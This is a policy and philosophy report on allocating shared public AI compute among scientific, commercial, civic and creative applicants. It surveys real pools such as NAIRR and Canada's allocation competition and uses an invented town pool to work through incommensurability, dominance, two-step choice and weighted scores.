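# Dividing shared AI compute among goods that have no common measure

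## Shared AI compute and the people who ask for it

Shared AI compute is processing power for training and running AI systems that a government, a funder or a community owns or pays for and divides among many users. Davies and Vipra (2025), in *Computing Commons*, define public compute loosely, as schemes that use government funds to give particular groups access to compute. Some schemes run their own supercomputers. Others give universities or firms vouchers to rent computers over the internet from a commercial cloud company. On a smaller scale, a town council or a charitable foundation can buy cloud time and share it among local projects. Any pool holds a fixed amount of compute at any one time, and the people who want it may be building a climate model, a shop's chatbot, a flood warning system or a theatre archive.

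### The GPU-hour

The usual unit of shared AI compute is the GPU-hour, which is one GPU running for one hour. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the chip on which most AI runs. Ten chips running for ten hours use 100 GPU-hours, as do 100 chips running for one hour. A single chip running all year uses 8,760.

Chips differ in speed, so an hour on one can do more computing than an hour on another. Pool owners therefore convert chip-hours into hours on a reference chip, often Nvidia's A100 or the newer, faster H100. Comparisons between pools are rough unless both owners use the same reference chip.

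Training, which means building a model from data, takes the most compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 language model, released in late 2024, took about 2.8 million GPU-hours, not counting earlier experiments. Fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing model with further examples, can take very little. Tim Dettmers and colleagues showed in *QLoRA* (2023) that one GPU could fine-tune a large open language model in 24 hours. Running a finished model takes little compute per question, but the use continues for as long as the service is offered. A public service that keeps four chips on day and night uses about 35,000 GPU-hours a year, even if few people use it at night.

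Most awards from public pools fall between these extremes. Under the UK government's guidance, *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, newcomers can receive up to 10,000 GPU-hours to test their code, small firms up to 20,000 to develop a product before launch, and larger teams between 50,000 and 150,000. DeepSeek's run would have used about nineteen of the largest awards. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, 2026) calculates that a university course with 150 students, each using a GPU for ten hours a week over two weeks, needs 3,000 GPU-hours.

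### Why pools exist when compute is for sale

Anyone with money can rent GPU-hours. If a cloud company charged $3 for each, the largest UK award would cost $450,000, more than most university departments or small charities can spare. In *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI*, Nagar and Eaves (2025) explain why the makers of some goods stay short of that money however useful their work is. Economists call a good "public" when nobody can be excluded from it and one person's use leaves no less for others. Scientific knowledge and Wikipedia are examples. The makers cannot charge for most of the benefit, so they depend on outside support, which must now cover chips as well as salaries.

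Others worry more about who controls the technology. *Public AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, describes a small group of companies that controls the leading models, the chips and the cloud systems that host them. Schneier, Hubbard and Nazir, in *Policy 101*, argue that publicly owned computing, data and models would make governments less dependent on those companies and would supply projects the companies neglect. But Davies and Vipra warn that vouchers may simply subsidise the established cloud companies, and that a publicly owned machine would still need chips from some supplier.

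Neither argument gives much reason to grant free compute to a start-up that intends to keep its profits. Nagar and Eaves suggest that young American firms may be able to rely on private investors instead. Governments that admit firms to their pools do so mainly for economic growth, so the test is whether the free hours produce business that would not have happened otherwise. Interface's *Making Public Compute Work for Applied AI Startups* (2026), a policy brief on Poland, addresses that question. Its interviews with five start-ups found demand in healthcare, space and defence, but neither of Poland's two public AI facilities had opened by then, so the firms could only say what they expected to want.

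These reasons favour different applicants. The public-goods argument supports a scientist and, equally, a theatre archive that puts its recordings online, while the growth argument supports a firm. Davies and Vipra see a tension between national competitiveness and a wide spread of public-interest uses, and an owner who adopts both aims starts with two standards for judging applicants.

### Four pools and the demand on them

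The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in the United States began as a pilot in 2024, led by the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds research. It combines time on federally supported supercomputers with cloud credits, models and software that companies donate. NSF counts over 800 research projects since the launch. In September 2026, the San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026) announced a $35 million award over five years to run a permanent operations centre.

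Nagar and Eaves estimated NAIRR's capacity in 2025 at roughly 5,000 H100s, which they judged too little for the country's researchers. Dahan's slides from January 2026 list 1,360 chips of the H100 generation at five federally supported sites, plus older chips and donated time. One donor, the cloud company Voltage Park, pledged a million H100-hours, equal to about 114 chips running for a year. Antypas (2025), in *Overview of NSF’s Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure*, reported more than 600 requests and 350 approved projects by April 2025. These counts do not measure how many hours applicants went without.

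Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) consists of two supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Zenith in Cambridge. It is free for scientists, public bodies, start-ups and small firms. Zenith recently replaced Dawn, which supported over 350 research projects, according to Cambridge University Hospitals. Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia chips, so it could supply at most 47.7 million chip-hours a year. The government plans to expand the whole resource twentyfold by 2030.

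*The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) describes two consultants' studies for the government. London Economics found that national AI compute capacity had met demand in the early phase, but was starting to come under strain as the state's venture fund for AI start-ups also handed out hours. Technopolis put current demand across the whole UK economy at 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year, rising to 1.1 trillion by 2031. It also estimated that national facilities meet about 15 per cent of current demand for advanced compute. These two estimates are hard to reconcile, because 15 per cent of 33 billion is about a hundred times what Isambard-AI can deliver. The 15 per cent figure probably reflects the survey's respondents, among whom users of the national machines were likely over-represented.

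EuroHPC, the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, is the EU body that funds and runs supercomputers together with member states. Nagar and Eaves put its budget at about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027. It has selected nineteen "AI factories", which are supercomputing centres with support staff for researchers, public bodies and firms, though not all of them are open. Plans for much larger "gigafactories" keep changing. According to Interface, the latest version has seven sites of 75,000 to 100,000 GPUs each. The debate about demand in Europe is the opposite of the one in Canada or America, because critics in Europe doubt that private firms will want this much public compute.

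The clearest measure of shortage comes from Canada. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025) allocates time on the national research computers through a yearly competition, and measures GPU time in reference GPU units running for a year. For 2025–26 it had 19,475 of these unit-years to offer and received 702 projects. It awarded 31 per cent of the GPU time that applicants requested, compared with 84 per cent for ordinary processors, the chips that run most non-AI software, so the shortage is mostly of GPUs.

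### Four kinds of use

Science has the most examples. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes a team at the University of California San Diego that is building a model to help plan brachytherapy for cervical cancer, a treatment that places a radiation source inside the body. The model analyses images of the tumour and nearby organs and predicts how a plan would affect healthy tissue.

Commercial users tend to want speed and confidentiality as well as compute hours. Interface interviewed five Polish start-ups, three of them in healthcare and life sciences. All five welcomed free compute, provided it came without much bureaucracy, protected their data and let them move easily to a commercial cloud as they grew.

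Requests to use compute for civic purposes often come from universities. Antypas lists a NAIRR project at Carnegie Mellon University that uses groups of drones to track wildfires and the movement of their smoke. Researchers applied for the compute, but fire crews and households downwind stand to benefit first.

Creative use is the hardest to find. None of the five projects that NSF chose to illustrate NAIRR's second anniversary is artistic. The closest sign of demand comes from academic research. According to Salmon, Technopolis found that the use of AI, or at least references to it, grew faster in arts and humanities research than in any other field, rising more than 200 per cent over five years. But that figure is based on papers by scholars who write about culture, so it doesn't count a youth group that wants to make a film. Such a group might want compute to restore old footage, and an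 archive might want it to transcribe recordings in a dialect that commercial speech software handles badly.

### The four steps of an allocation

An owner who divides a pool takes four decisions, and NAIRR's procedure, as Dahan sets it out, shows each of them.

The owner of shared compute decides who may apply for it. A NAIRR project must have an AI component, its team must work through an eligible organisation based in the United States, and it must use its hours within twelve months and publish what it produces. Rules like these exclude many possible uses before anyone reads an application. For example, a firm that wants to keep its model secret cannot meet the publication requirement.

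Two or more reviewers then judge each proposal, which is under three pages, on six criteria: its fit with NAIRR's priorities, its readiness, its feasibility, its need for the resources, the team's experience, and whether the estimate of hours is sound. Most of these concern whether the team can use the machine well, and only the fit with priorities concerns the purpose of the work.

The owner must then combine the judgements to decide who goes first. This hardly matters while hours are plentiful, because every applicant who is good enough gets some. When hours run short, someone has to choose between the cancer model and the drones. The owner can add up marks into one score, as Canada's Alliance does, charge a price, count residents' votes or draw lots. It can also avoid comparing different kinds of use by giving each its own share beforehand.

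Last, the owner awards the hours. NAIRR's matching committee, which includes a representative of every organisation that supplies resources, assigns projects to machines and may award a different amount than the applicant requested. An award smaller than the request hurts some applicants far more than others. With a third of the hours, a scientist can often train a smaller model, but an advice service that has to answer people all year would run out after about four months.

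### An example pool

Real pools differ in so many ways that it is hard to isolate the effect of the method used to divide them. To hold everything else constant, this paragraph uses a small invented pool, in which a town has 100 units of compute to divide, each worth 1,000 GPU-hours. The total of 100,000 GPU-hours is what eleven or twelve chips provide in a year, and a single large UK award could be as big. Eight applicants ask for 160 units in total, and reviewers have scored each application out of 10 on the same three criteria.

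| Application | Kind of use | Cost (units) | Research merit | Economic return | Public benefit | Supporters among 100 residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 Protein model | Scientific | 40 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 60 |
| S2 Climate model | Scientific | 30 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 60 |
| C1 Factory-inspection start-up | Commercial | 30 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 60 |
| C2 Retail chatbot | Commercial | 20 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 20 |
| V1 Benefits-advice assistant | Civic | 15 | 4 | 3 | 9 | 25 |
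| V2 Flood-warning tool | Civic | 10 | 5 | 2 | 9 | 25 |
| A1 Dialect theatre archive | Creative | 10 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 15 |
| A2 Youth film workshop | Creative | 5 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 15 |

The supporters form three separate groups. Sixty residents support S1, S2 and C1, and twenty of those sixty also support C2. Another twenty-five support V1 and V2, and the remaining fifteen support A1 and A2. Unless a method allows partial grants, an application gets all the compute it requests or none.

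Scientific applications account for 70 of the 160 units, commercial ones for 50, civic ones for 25 and creative ones for 15. The two creative projects together use fewer units than the retail chatbot alone, so a town would save very little compute by leaving them out.

Every application has a mark on every criterion, including criteria the applicants never had in mind. The youth film workshop's 1 for economic return is fair, but it does not measure how well the workshop teaches film. Marks within a column can be compared, so the protein model's higher mark for research merit means that reviewers think it is stronger research than the retail chatbot. But the protein model's 9 for research merit does not make its achievement equal to that of the flood-warning tool, which has a 9 for public benefit, because marks in different columns cannot be compared in this way.

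## What it means for goods to have no common measure

Philosophers call two values incommensurable when no common scale measures both, as with the protein model's research merit and the flood-warning tool's public benefit. The philosopher Ruth Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, traces the word to the Pythagoreans of ancient Greece, who found that no ratio of whole numbers relates the side of a square to its diagonal. The two lengths can still be compared, since the diagonal is clearly longer. Chang warns that people easily assume that values with no common scale can't be compared.

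### Three separate claims

Two values, such as scientific knowledge and the survival of a local dialect, are incommensurable if no common unit measures both. If they shared a unit, as lengths share the metre, the town could say that one project is worth three times as much as another. The GPU-hour can't serve as that unit, because it measures what a project uses, not what it achieves. Chang distinguishes a weak version of the claim, that no single unit measures all values, from a strong version, that no two values share a unit. Even the weak version gives the town reason to doubt that a single score can measure the worth of eight very different applications.

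Two options, such as two applications, are incomparable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. Options can be comparable even when the goods they serve are incommensurable. The flood-warning tool outscores the youth film workshop on all three criteria, so a panel that accepts those criteria can rank it higher without knowing how much better it is.

A comparison also needs a respect in which one thing can be better than another, which Chang calls a "covering consideration". On economic return, the factory-inspection start-up beats the theatre archive 9 to 2, so the comparison is easy. It becomes hard when the consideration is as broad as what the town should get from its compute pool.

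Chang proposes that two options can be on a par, meaning that they can be compared although neither is better and they are not equal. Most people assume that better, worse and equal are the only possible relations between values, as longer, shorter and equal are for sticks. Chang adds parity as a fourth, and therefore calls two options "incomparable" only if none of the four relations holds between them, which is a narrower definition than the one above.

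Writers use "incommensurable" in conflicting ways. The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equal. The 2007 version reserved the word for the lack of a common measure, which is how this report uses it.

### The small-improvement argument

Andersson and Herlitz, in the 2022 essay collection *Value Incommensurability*, call the small-improvement argument the most influential argument that one option can be neither better than, worse than, nor equal to another. It goes back to work on preferences in the 1950s. The philosopher Joseph Raz gave a well-known version about a person who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist.

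The town's panel can apply the argument to the protein model (S1) and the dialect theatre archive (A1), setting aside their costs and asking only which would do the town more good.

1. Neither seems better. The protein model is much the stronger research, while the archive would keep a part of the town's life that nobody else is going to preserve.
2. Now improve the archive a little. It will transcribe ten more recordings with the same hours. The improved archive is better than the original one.
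3. The improved archive still doesn't seem better than the protein model. A reviewer who was torn before is unlikely to say that ten recordings settled it.
4. Suppose the original archive and the protein model had been exactly equal. Whatever is better than one of two equal things is better than the other too, so the improved archive would have to beat the protein model. Step 3 denies that it does.

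So the two were not equal, and by step 1 neither was better. When a pair of scales is balanced, adding a single gram to one pan brings it down. In close judgements between unlike goods, a small improvement to one rarely settles which is better.

In *Toward a Hybrid Theory of How to Allocate Health-related Resources* (2023), the philosopher Anders Herlitz applies the same reasoning to public budgets. One allocation of health funds yields 30,000 quality-adjusted life years (years lived multiplied by the quality of health in them) and scores 0.5 for meeting the most severe needs. Another yields 20,000 and scores 0.7. Suppose neither is better. If they were equal, one extra quality-adjusted life year would make the first better. Herlitz finds that hard to believe, so he concludes that they are not equal.

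The argument has limits, because a large enough improvement would settle the comparison, as it would if the archive turned out to hold the only recordings of the dialect. An excellent scientific project can also be better than a feeble artistic one, even though science and art have no common scale. Elizabeth Anderson, whose conditions Andersson and Herlitz set out, expects comparison to fail when two goods meet a standard in very different ways, neither is grossly better in its own way, and neither way is superior in itself. In a compute pool, comparison is therefore likely to fail between strong applications of different kinds.

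Steps 1 and 3 also rest on how things seem to the panel, and philosophers disagree about what those appearances show.

### Four readings of the result

Raz holds that the protein model and the archive are incomparable, as they appear to be. For him, the mark of incomparability is that a small improvement to one does not make it better than the other. On this view the town has good reasons to fund each, neither set of reasons defeats the other, and it may reasonably fund either.

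Raz also thinks that some goods depend on a refusal to trade them. A person who is offered a large sum to leave a spouse for a month is indignant, and someone who saw nothing odd in the offer would lack something that kind of companionship requires. Chang replies that this example suggests an emphatic comparison, since people who refuse to sell a friendship think it matters more than money. The same reply would apply to a town that refused to give up its archive at any price.

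Chang reads the small-improvement argument as evidence of parity. She imagines making the archive slightly worse, one step at a time, until it consists of one inaudible tape. The protein model is clearly better than that tape, so the two are comparable. Each step changes the archive only a little and in one respect, and Chang argues that so small a change cannot make a comparable pair incomparable. The original archive must therefore also be comparable with the protein model, although it is neither better, worse nor equal.

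Critics such as Luke Elson question the argument, which resembles the paradox of the heap. Removing one grain never seems to destroy a heap, yet removing enough grains leaves nothing. The dispute matters in practice if Chang is right that a choice is justified only when the options stand in some positive relation. A panel could then justify funding the archive if the two options are on a par, but not if they are incomparable.

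John Broome, a moral philosopher with a chapter in the collection, attributes the difficulty to vagueness. In a row of colours from red to purple, some are definitely redder than a given reddish orange and some definitely aren't, but "redder" has no sharp boundary for those in between. "Better" could work the same way. If the town lined up every possible archive from worst to best, there would be a stretch where it was neither definitely true nor definitely false that the archive was better than the protein model. That stretch could be wide, and the choices within it could matter a great deal.

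Broome once relied on a principle that rules out every possibility except vagueness. It says that if it is definitely false that the archive is better than the protein model, but not definitely false that the protein model is better than the archive, then the protein model is definitely better. The reasoning is that the protein model has the higher standing. Elson found a counterexample, and Broome now accepts that the principle fails in some cases.

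Broome's newer argument concerns a sequence of choices. Suppose that on Monday the town turns down the improved archive in favour of the protein model. On Tuesday, when the improved archive is no longer available, it gives up the protein model for the original archive. The town ends up with the original archive when it could have had the improved one. If the options are incomparable, both choices were permissible, and it is hard to say where the town went wrong. If "better" is instead vague, one of the choices was a mistake, even if nothing determines which, because however we make the word precise, either the improved archive beats the protein model or the protein model beats the original archive.

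This is an advantage, but only in explaining sequences, and a defender of incomparability can reply that the town did nothing wrong and merely ended up with a bad result. Raz, for example, accepts both vagueness and incomparability.

On the last reading, one option is better or the two are exactly equal, but nobody knows which. Donald Regan has argued along these lines. Ignorance does explain some hard comparisons. The panel might stop hesitating if it learned that a university already holds copies of all the recordings. But even with a full account of what each project would achieve over the next twenty years, many people would still be torn, and Herlitz doubts that any further information would help them.

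Only the ignorance reading implies that paying for more reviews could be worthwhile for a pool's owner. Otherwise, Herlitz thinks the choice of reading matters little for allocation, as long as nobody can settle which option is better.

### Ordering applications without weights

A panel can still rank some applications. One application beats another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Economists call this dominance. The panel doesn't need to weight the criteria in these cases, because any reasonable weighting would give the same order.

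Eight applications make 28 pairs. In the example pool, dominance settles five of them:

- The factory-inspection start-up (C1) beats the retail chatbot (C2), with 6, 9 and 3 against 4, 8 and 2.
- The climate model (S2) beats the theatre archive (A1). They tie on public benefit, and the climate model leads on the other two criteria.
- The benefits-advice assistant (V1) beats the youth film workshop (A2).
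- The flood-warning tool (V2) beats both creative projects, though it ties with the archive on research merit and economic return.

The other 23 pairs remain undecided, including every pair that contains the protein model. Herlitz expects that, in general, the options left after removing the plainly inferior ones will be hard to compare, so hard cases will be concentrated near the top.

Four of the five verdicts go against creative projects because none of the three criteria covers artistic or cultural value. If the panel added a criterion for that value and the two creative projects scored highest on it, those four verdicts would disappear and only the start-up's win over the chatbot could remain. Ordering projects without weights therefore removes one source of bias but leaves another, because somebody still has to choose the criteria.

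If the panel counts needing less compute as another advantage, the start-up no longer beats the chatbot, because it needs 30 units and the chatbot needs 20. Nor does the climate model beat the archive, because it needs three times as many units. Of the five verdicts, the only one that still holds is that the flood-warning tool beats the archive, because both need 10 units.

An application that loses to another on every criterion does not always deserve refusal. Suppose the town funds both scientific projects and both civic ones, which takes 95 units. The youth film workshop loses to both civic projects on every criterion, but it needs exactly the 5 units that remain, and nothing else on the list would fit. Refusing it would leave those units idle.

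### Whether every division reveals an exchange rate

An economist may object that the town compares these goods even if it denies doing so. The pool is limited, so hours given to one project are unavailable to the others. The protein model needs 40 units, as much as the four civic and creative projects combined. If the town funds the protein model instead of those four, it shows that it values the model at least as much as all of them together. Calling the goods incommensurable would then only hide how the town has valued them.

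The objection can be put in numbers. Let *r*, *e* and *p* be the weights that the town gives to a point of research merit, economic return and public benefit. The protein model has marks of 9, 5 and 4, and the flood-warning tool has 5, 2 and 9. If the town prefers the protein model, then:

9*r* + 5*e* + 4*p* ≥ 5*r* + 2*e* + 9*p*, which simplifies to 4*r* + 3*e* ≥ 5*p*.

If research merit and economic return count equally, a point of public benefit is worth at most 1.4 points of either. After seeing enough choices, an observer could narrow the town's exchange rate to a nearly exact figure.

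Any division of the hours implies a rate of exchange between the goods, but that rate doesn't justify the division. A town that gave the hours to the mayor's cousin or tossed a coin for them would have an implied rate, but nobody would cite it to defend the award. Herlitz argues similarly that officials setting health budgets can always rank the alternatives somehow, but that an unjustified ranking, applied year after year, may systematically harm some group.

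The objection also assumes that anyone who chooses an option must think it better. Broome rejects this, although he believes that incommensurable options are only vaguely ranked. His example is Buridan's ass, the donkey in the story that starved between two piles of hay because it had no reason to prefer either. The donkey's paralysis was a failure of reason, since a person may rationally take one pile without judging it better.

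Sometimes there is no rate for choices to reveal. Suppose the town funds the protein model over the flood-warning tool this year. Next year the protein team's mark for economic return rises from 5 to 6, and the town picks the flood-warning tool. The first choice requires 4*r* + 3*e* ≥ 5*p*, and the second requires 4*r* + 4*e* ≤ 5*p*. Both can hold only if economic return has no weight. An economist would call this town inconsistent, and the objection still has some force here because inconsistent choices can leave everyone worse off.

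That is a reason to choose consistently, and an owner could do so by adopting an exchange rate between the goods for convenience. Aristotle held that money doesn't truly measure all goods but suggested, on Chang's account, that a stipulated currency might be good enough for practical purposes. But many different rates would make the town's choices equally consistent, and each would favour different applicants.

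### Choosing in two steps

If the criteria leave several applications, the owner needs another way to choose among them. The economist Amartya Sen distinguished an optimal option, which is at least as good as every alternative, from a maximal one, which is not worse than any alternative. Under dominance, the example pool has no optimal application but five maximal ones: the two scientific projects, the two civic projects and the factory-inspection start-up. Sen thought choosing any maximal option was justified. Herlitz disagrees where public money is involved, because telling unsuccessful applicants that the winner was "not worse than anything else" is a weak explanation.

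Herlitz therefore proposes choosing in two steps. The criteria first remove every option that is worse than another available option, and a second rule then picks among the rest. Herlitz wants that rule to come from commitments a society knowingly makes through democratic institutions, for example to solidarity with the weak or to rewarding merit. Herlitz and Sadek (2021), in *Social Choice, Nondeterminacy, and Public Reasoning*, assign the second step to public deliberation. An owner of compute could also draw lots for the second step.

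Herlitz sees an opportunity in the fact that expert criteria don't always settle which project to fund. If they did, residents could only accept the answer. When the criteria sometimes leave several options open, residents can choose among them through a fair procedure, while the criteria still rule out waste and discrimination that a procedure alone might allow. Incommensurability protects this role for residents better than ties would. Correcting one project's budget by a few pounds would break an exact tie and end the residents' say, but it wouldn't settle a choice between incommensurable projects. The drawback is that officials with more discretion also have more room for prejudice, so the fairness of the procedure is important.

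Under the two-step method, removing an option that nobody was going to choose can change which option wins. *Nondeterminacy, Two-Step Models, and Justified Choice* (Herlitz, 2019) identifies this logical problem before proposing its own version of the method. For example, the town might have three applicants for a single award and a second rule that funds the cheapest remaining application.

| Application | Research merit | Economic return | Public benefit | Cost (units) |
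|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2 Climate model | 8 | 4 | 6 | 30 |
| C2 Retail chatbot | 4 | 8 | 2 | 20 |
| A1 Dialect theatre archive | 5 | 2 | 6 | 10 |

The first step eliminates the archive because the climate model ranks above it on the criteria. The criteria rank neither the climate model nor the chatbot above the other, so the choice goes to the chatbot, which is cheaper.

Now suppose the climate team withdraws. Nothing beats the archive any longer, so the archive survives the first step and wins the second because it is cheaper than the chatbot. The chatbot firm loses the award because a rival it had already defeated withdrew.

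This breaks a condition that theorists call basic contraction consistency, which requires that an option acceptable in a larger set also be acceptable in any subset that contains it. In practice, the chatbot firm would gain by persuading the climate team to stay in the competition, and the panel would struggle to explain the result to either loser. Comparing the applications two at a time doesn't help, because the ranking is circular. The climate model beats the archive on the criteria, the archive beats the chatbot on cost, and the chatbot beats the climate model on cost.

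The problem is that the second rule has nothing to do with the criteria and can reverse their results. Herlitz proposes allowing only second rules that specify how the original criteria weigh against one another. The town might decide, for example, that public benefit comes first and research merit breaks ties. The order is then climate model, archive, chatbot, and withdrawing a loser can't change the winner. The drawback is that the second step produces a single ranking after all, though the town chose it openly.

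Drawing lots among the unbeaten applications also avoids the problem. These applications remain unbeaten when another applicant withdraws, so a withdrawal can never exclude them from the draw.

### One number or several

Health economists have long faced the town's problem on a larger scale. Cost-effectiveness analysis compares treatments' benefits with their costs, and usually expresses the benefits as one number. Herlitz (2025), in *Effectiveness analysis and value incommensurability*, argues that if some benefits are incommensurable, meaning that none can be shown to be better and they are not equal, both of the obvious responses available to analysts are problematic.

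An analysis can use several numbers instead of one. Herlitz imagines two medical technologies. P adds 10 years of life and 1.6 units of improved quality, while Q adds 8 years and 4 units. If the two numbers are added together, Q wins by 12 to 11.6. If they are kept separate, neither technology ranks above the other, which may be the more honest result. The analysis can still reject a third technology that matches Q on quality but adds only 7 years.

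Separate numbers have a drawback that Herlitz calls value leakage. Imagine that the town runs two panels. The spring panel can fund the original archive or the chatbot, and the autumn panel can fund an improved archive or the chatbot. Both versions of the archive need the same number of hours. The spring panel chooses the archive and the autumn panel chooses the chatbot. Each choice is defensible, but together they give the town the original archive and a chatbot, when it could have had the improved archive and a chatbot for the same hours. In Herlitz's illustration, a loss of $10 on each pair of choices grows to $10,000 over a thousand repetitions. A single panel that saw both decisions would avoid the loss, but public pools often make awards through separate calls and committees.

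The other response is to keep the single number and treat it as a useful fiction. A careful analyst can make it agree with every settled comparison, which prevents leakage. The difficulty lies in the comparisons that are not settled. *Effectiveness analysis and value incommensurability* gives a simple case in which A is better than B, and C is incommensurable with both. One scale that ranks A above B puts C at the top, and another puts it at the bottom.

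The three applicants for the single award are related in the same way. Every acceptable scale puts the climate model above the archive. A scale that gives most weight to economic return puts the chatbot above both, and one that gives most weight to public benefit puts it below both. Better reviewers can reduce ordinary errors in the marks, but they can't find the correct place for the chatbot if there isn't one. A town that uses a single scale anyway needs some other reason for choosing that scale, because the choice decides whether the chatbot gets its hours.

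## Ranking applications by score or by price

In the yearly Resource Allocation Competition of the Digital Research Alliance of Canada, reviewers give each application one score out of 5, and the amount of compute an applicant receives depends largely on that score.

### Canada's competition

Only faculty members at Canadian academic institutions can lead an application. In the Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *RAC application guide* for the round decided in spring 2026, the minimum request is 25 reference GPU units for a year. The Alliance counts an H100 chip as 12.2 units, so the minimum is about two H100s running all year, or 18,000 H100-hours. Researchers who need less can use idle chips, but without priority. The four civic and creative projects in the example pool ask for between 5,000 and 15,000 GPU-hours each, so all of them would be too small to enter if those are H100-hours.

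Applicants submit up to ten pages and pick one of ten review committees, which range from astronomy to the humanities and social sciences. Technical staff check that the request is reasonable and suits the machine, and volunteer experts from universities score the project.

In 2025 the experts judged scientific excellence, feasibility, whether the compute requested suited the project's objectives, and how likely the team was to use it efficiently. For 2026 the Alliance dropped the scientific excellence criterion. Reviewers now judge feasibility on what the research will do and deliver, "and not on why it is important". Research methods count for 70 per cent of the score, and the team's management and computing skills for 30 per cent. Reviewers still make some judgement of worth under methods, where they consider whether a project is likely to advance its field.

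This change spares reviewers much of the comparison between unlike goods. The New Jersey Institute of Technology takes the same approach to large requests. Its computing board considers whether a project needs the resources and will use them well, but not its general scientific merit, according to NJIT's *Review and Evaluation*. The drawback is that a trivial project with an excellent plan can outscore an important one with a vague plan.

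A single scale also works only if a score means the same thing in every committee. If humanities reviewers mark more generously than astronomers, humanities projects gain hours for reasons unrelated to quality. Scores can also differ in meaning when awards are renewed. Under the Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *RAC Fast Track Application Guide*, researchers can renew an award for up to two years without new peer review, and the Alliance reuses the old score. In 2026, projects whose scores partly reflected scientific excellence could therefore compete with projects that reviewers had not assessed for it.

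### From a score to an award

Applications that score 2.0 or lower get nothing. The others usually get part of what they asked for, because the Alliance cuts requests to fit the machines' capacity. The slides *2022 CPU Scaling Functions* (2022) explain the method for CPUs. It starts from an application's percentile rank, so a project that scores above 85 per cent of the others gets 85 per cent of its request.

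The Alliance then cuts large requests by a greater percentage, using brackets like those of an income tax. For 2021 it took nothing from the part of a request below 100 core-years (a core-year is one processor core running for a year), 24 per cent from the part between 100 and 999, and 38 per cent from anything above that. It had little choice, because about one application in six fell in the top bracket, and these made up 72 per cent of the time requested.

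| Score | Request (core-years) | Award (core-years) | Share of request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 | 4,320 | 2,792 | 65% |
| 4.8 | 230 | 199 | 86% |
| 4.0 | 2,700 | 1,300 | 48% |
| 4.0 | 225 | 158 | 70% |
| 3.1 | 1,050 | 187 | 18% |
| 3.1 | 321 | 116 | 36% |
| 3.1 | 53 | 53 | 100% |

Most scores are high, with an average of 3.9 in 2025, so ranking them by percentile turns small differences in score into large differences in rank. Among requests of a few hundred core-years, an application that scored 4.8 received 86 per cent of the amount requested and one that scored 3.1 received 36 per cent. But scores hardly affected the smallest requests, because the Alliance set a minimum award of 50 core-years for every application that scored at least 3.0.

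GPU awards are harder to predict. The Alliance considers the overall score, the technical justification, the team's past use of GPUs, the size of the research group and the research area. It doesn't publish weights for these factors, so applicants can't work out their award from their score. It gives artificial intelligence and machine learning as examples of research areas, but doesn't state whether they raise or lower an award. An official can therefore favour one field over another after the reviewers have finished.

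In 2025, applicants received 13,673 of the 43,862 GPU-unit-years they requested, or 31 per cent. The previous year's share was 21 per cent, according to the Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *2024 Resource Allocations Competition Results*. Capacity had tripled, but requests had nearly doubled, so most applicants still received far less than they wanted. In the 2026 round, a project on the welfare of dairy cows and poultry received 10 GPU-unit-years on one machine, according to A2I2's *Suresh Neethirajan Awarded National High-Performance Computing Allocation through DRAC* (2026). Since the minimum request for any machine is 25, the project apparently received at most 40 per cent of what it asked for.

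These percentages overstate the shortage somewhat. The Alliance reports that most applicants ask for more GPU time than they need and then leave some of it unused. It also awarded only 70 per cent of its GPU capacity in 2025 and left the rest open to researchers without awards. If it had awarded all its capacity, it would have met 44 per cent of requests.

### Composite scores in the example pool

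The town can't copy the 2026 criteria if it wants its pool to serve particular goods, because a good plan for a chatbot and a good plan for an archive would earn the same score. It needs a composite score, which multiplies each mark by a weight and adds the results:

score = *w*₁ × research merit + *w*₂ × economic return + *w*₃ × public benefit

The weights add up to 1. The town funds applications from the highest score downwards and skips any that needs more compute than is left. The table gives the scores under three sets of weights, each listed in the order research merit, economic return and public benefit.

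| Application | Cost (units) | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 Protein model | 40 | 6.8 (funded) | 5.2 (funded) | 4.8 |
| S2 Climate model | 30 | 6.4 (funded) | 6.0 (funded) | 5.6 (funded) |
| C1 Factory-inspection start-up | 30 | 6.3 (funded) | 4.8 | 5.1 (funded) |
| C2 Retail chatbot | 20 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| V1 Benefits-advice assistant | 15 | 4.7 | 6.8 (funded) | 6.7 (funded) |
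| V2 Flood-warning tool | 10 | 4.9 | 6.8 (funded) | 6.5 (funded) |
| A1 Dialect theatre archive | 10 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 4.7 (funded) |
| A2 Youth film workshop | 5 | 2.7 | 4.8 (funded) | 4.7 (funded) |

With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the two scientific projects and the factory-inspection start-up use all 100 units, and the civic and creative projects get nothing. With weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the town funds both civic projects, both scientific projects and the film workshop, and the commercial projects get nothing. The archive outscores the workshop, but it needs 10 units and only 5 remain.

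With some weights, a composite score can leave room for all four kinds of use. If the town moves 0.1 of the weight from research merit to economic return, the start-up ranks above the protein model, which then no longer fits, and both creative projects get their hours. But this result depends on a small change in weights that nobody could defend as more accurate, and on where the largest request happens to fall in the ranking.

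A criterion's influence also depends on how widely its marks vary. If reviewers gave every project either 6 or 7 for public benefit, that criterion could separate two projects by only 0.6 points, even with a weight of 0.6. Research merit, with marks from 2 to 9 and a weight of 0.2, could separate them by 1.4. Research merit would then largely determine the ranking, although the town meant to put public benefit first.

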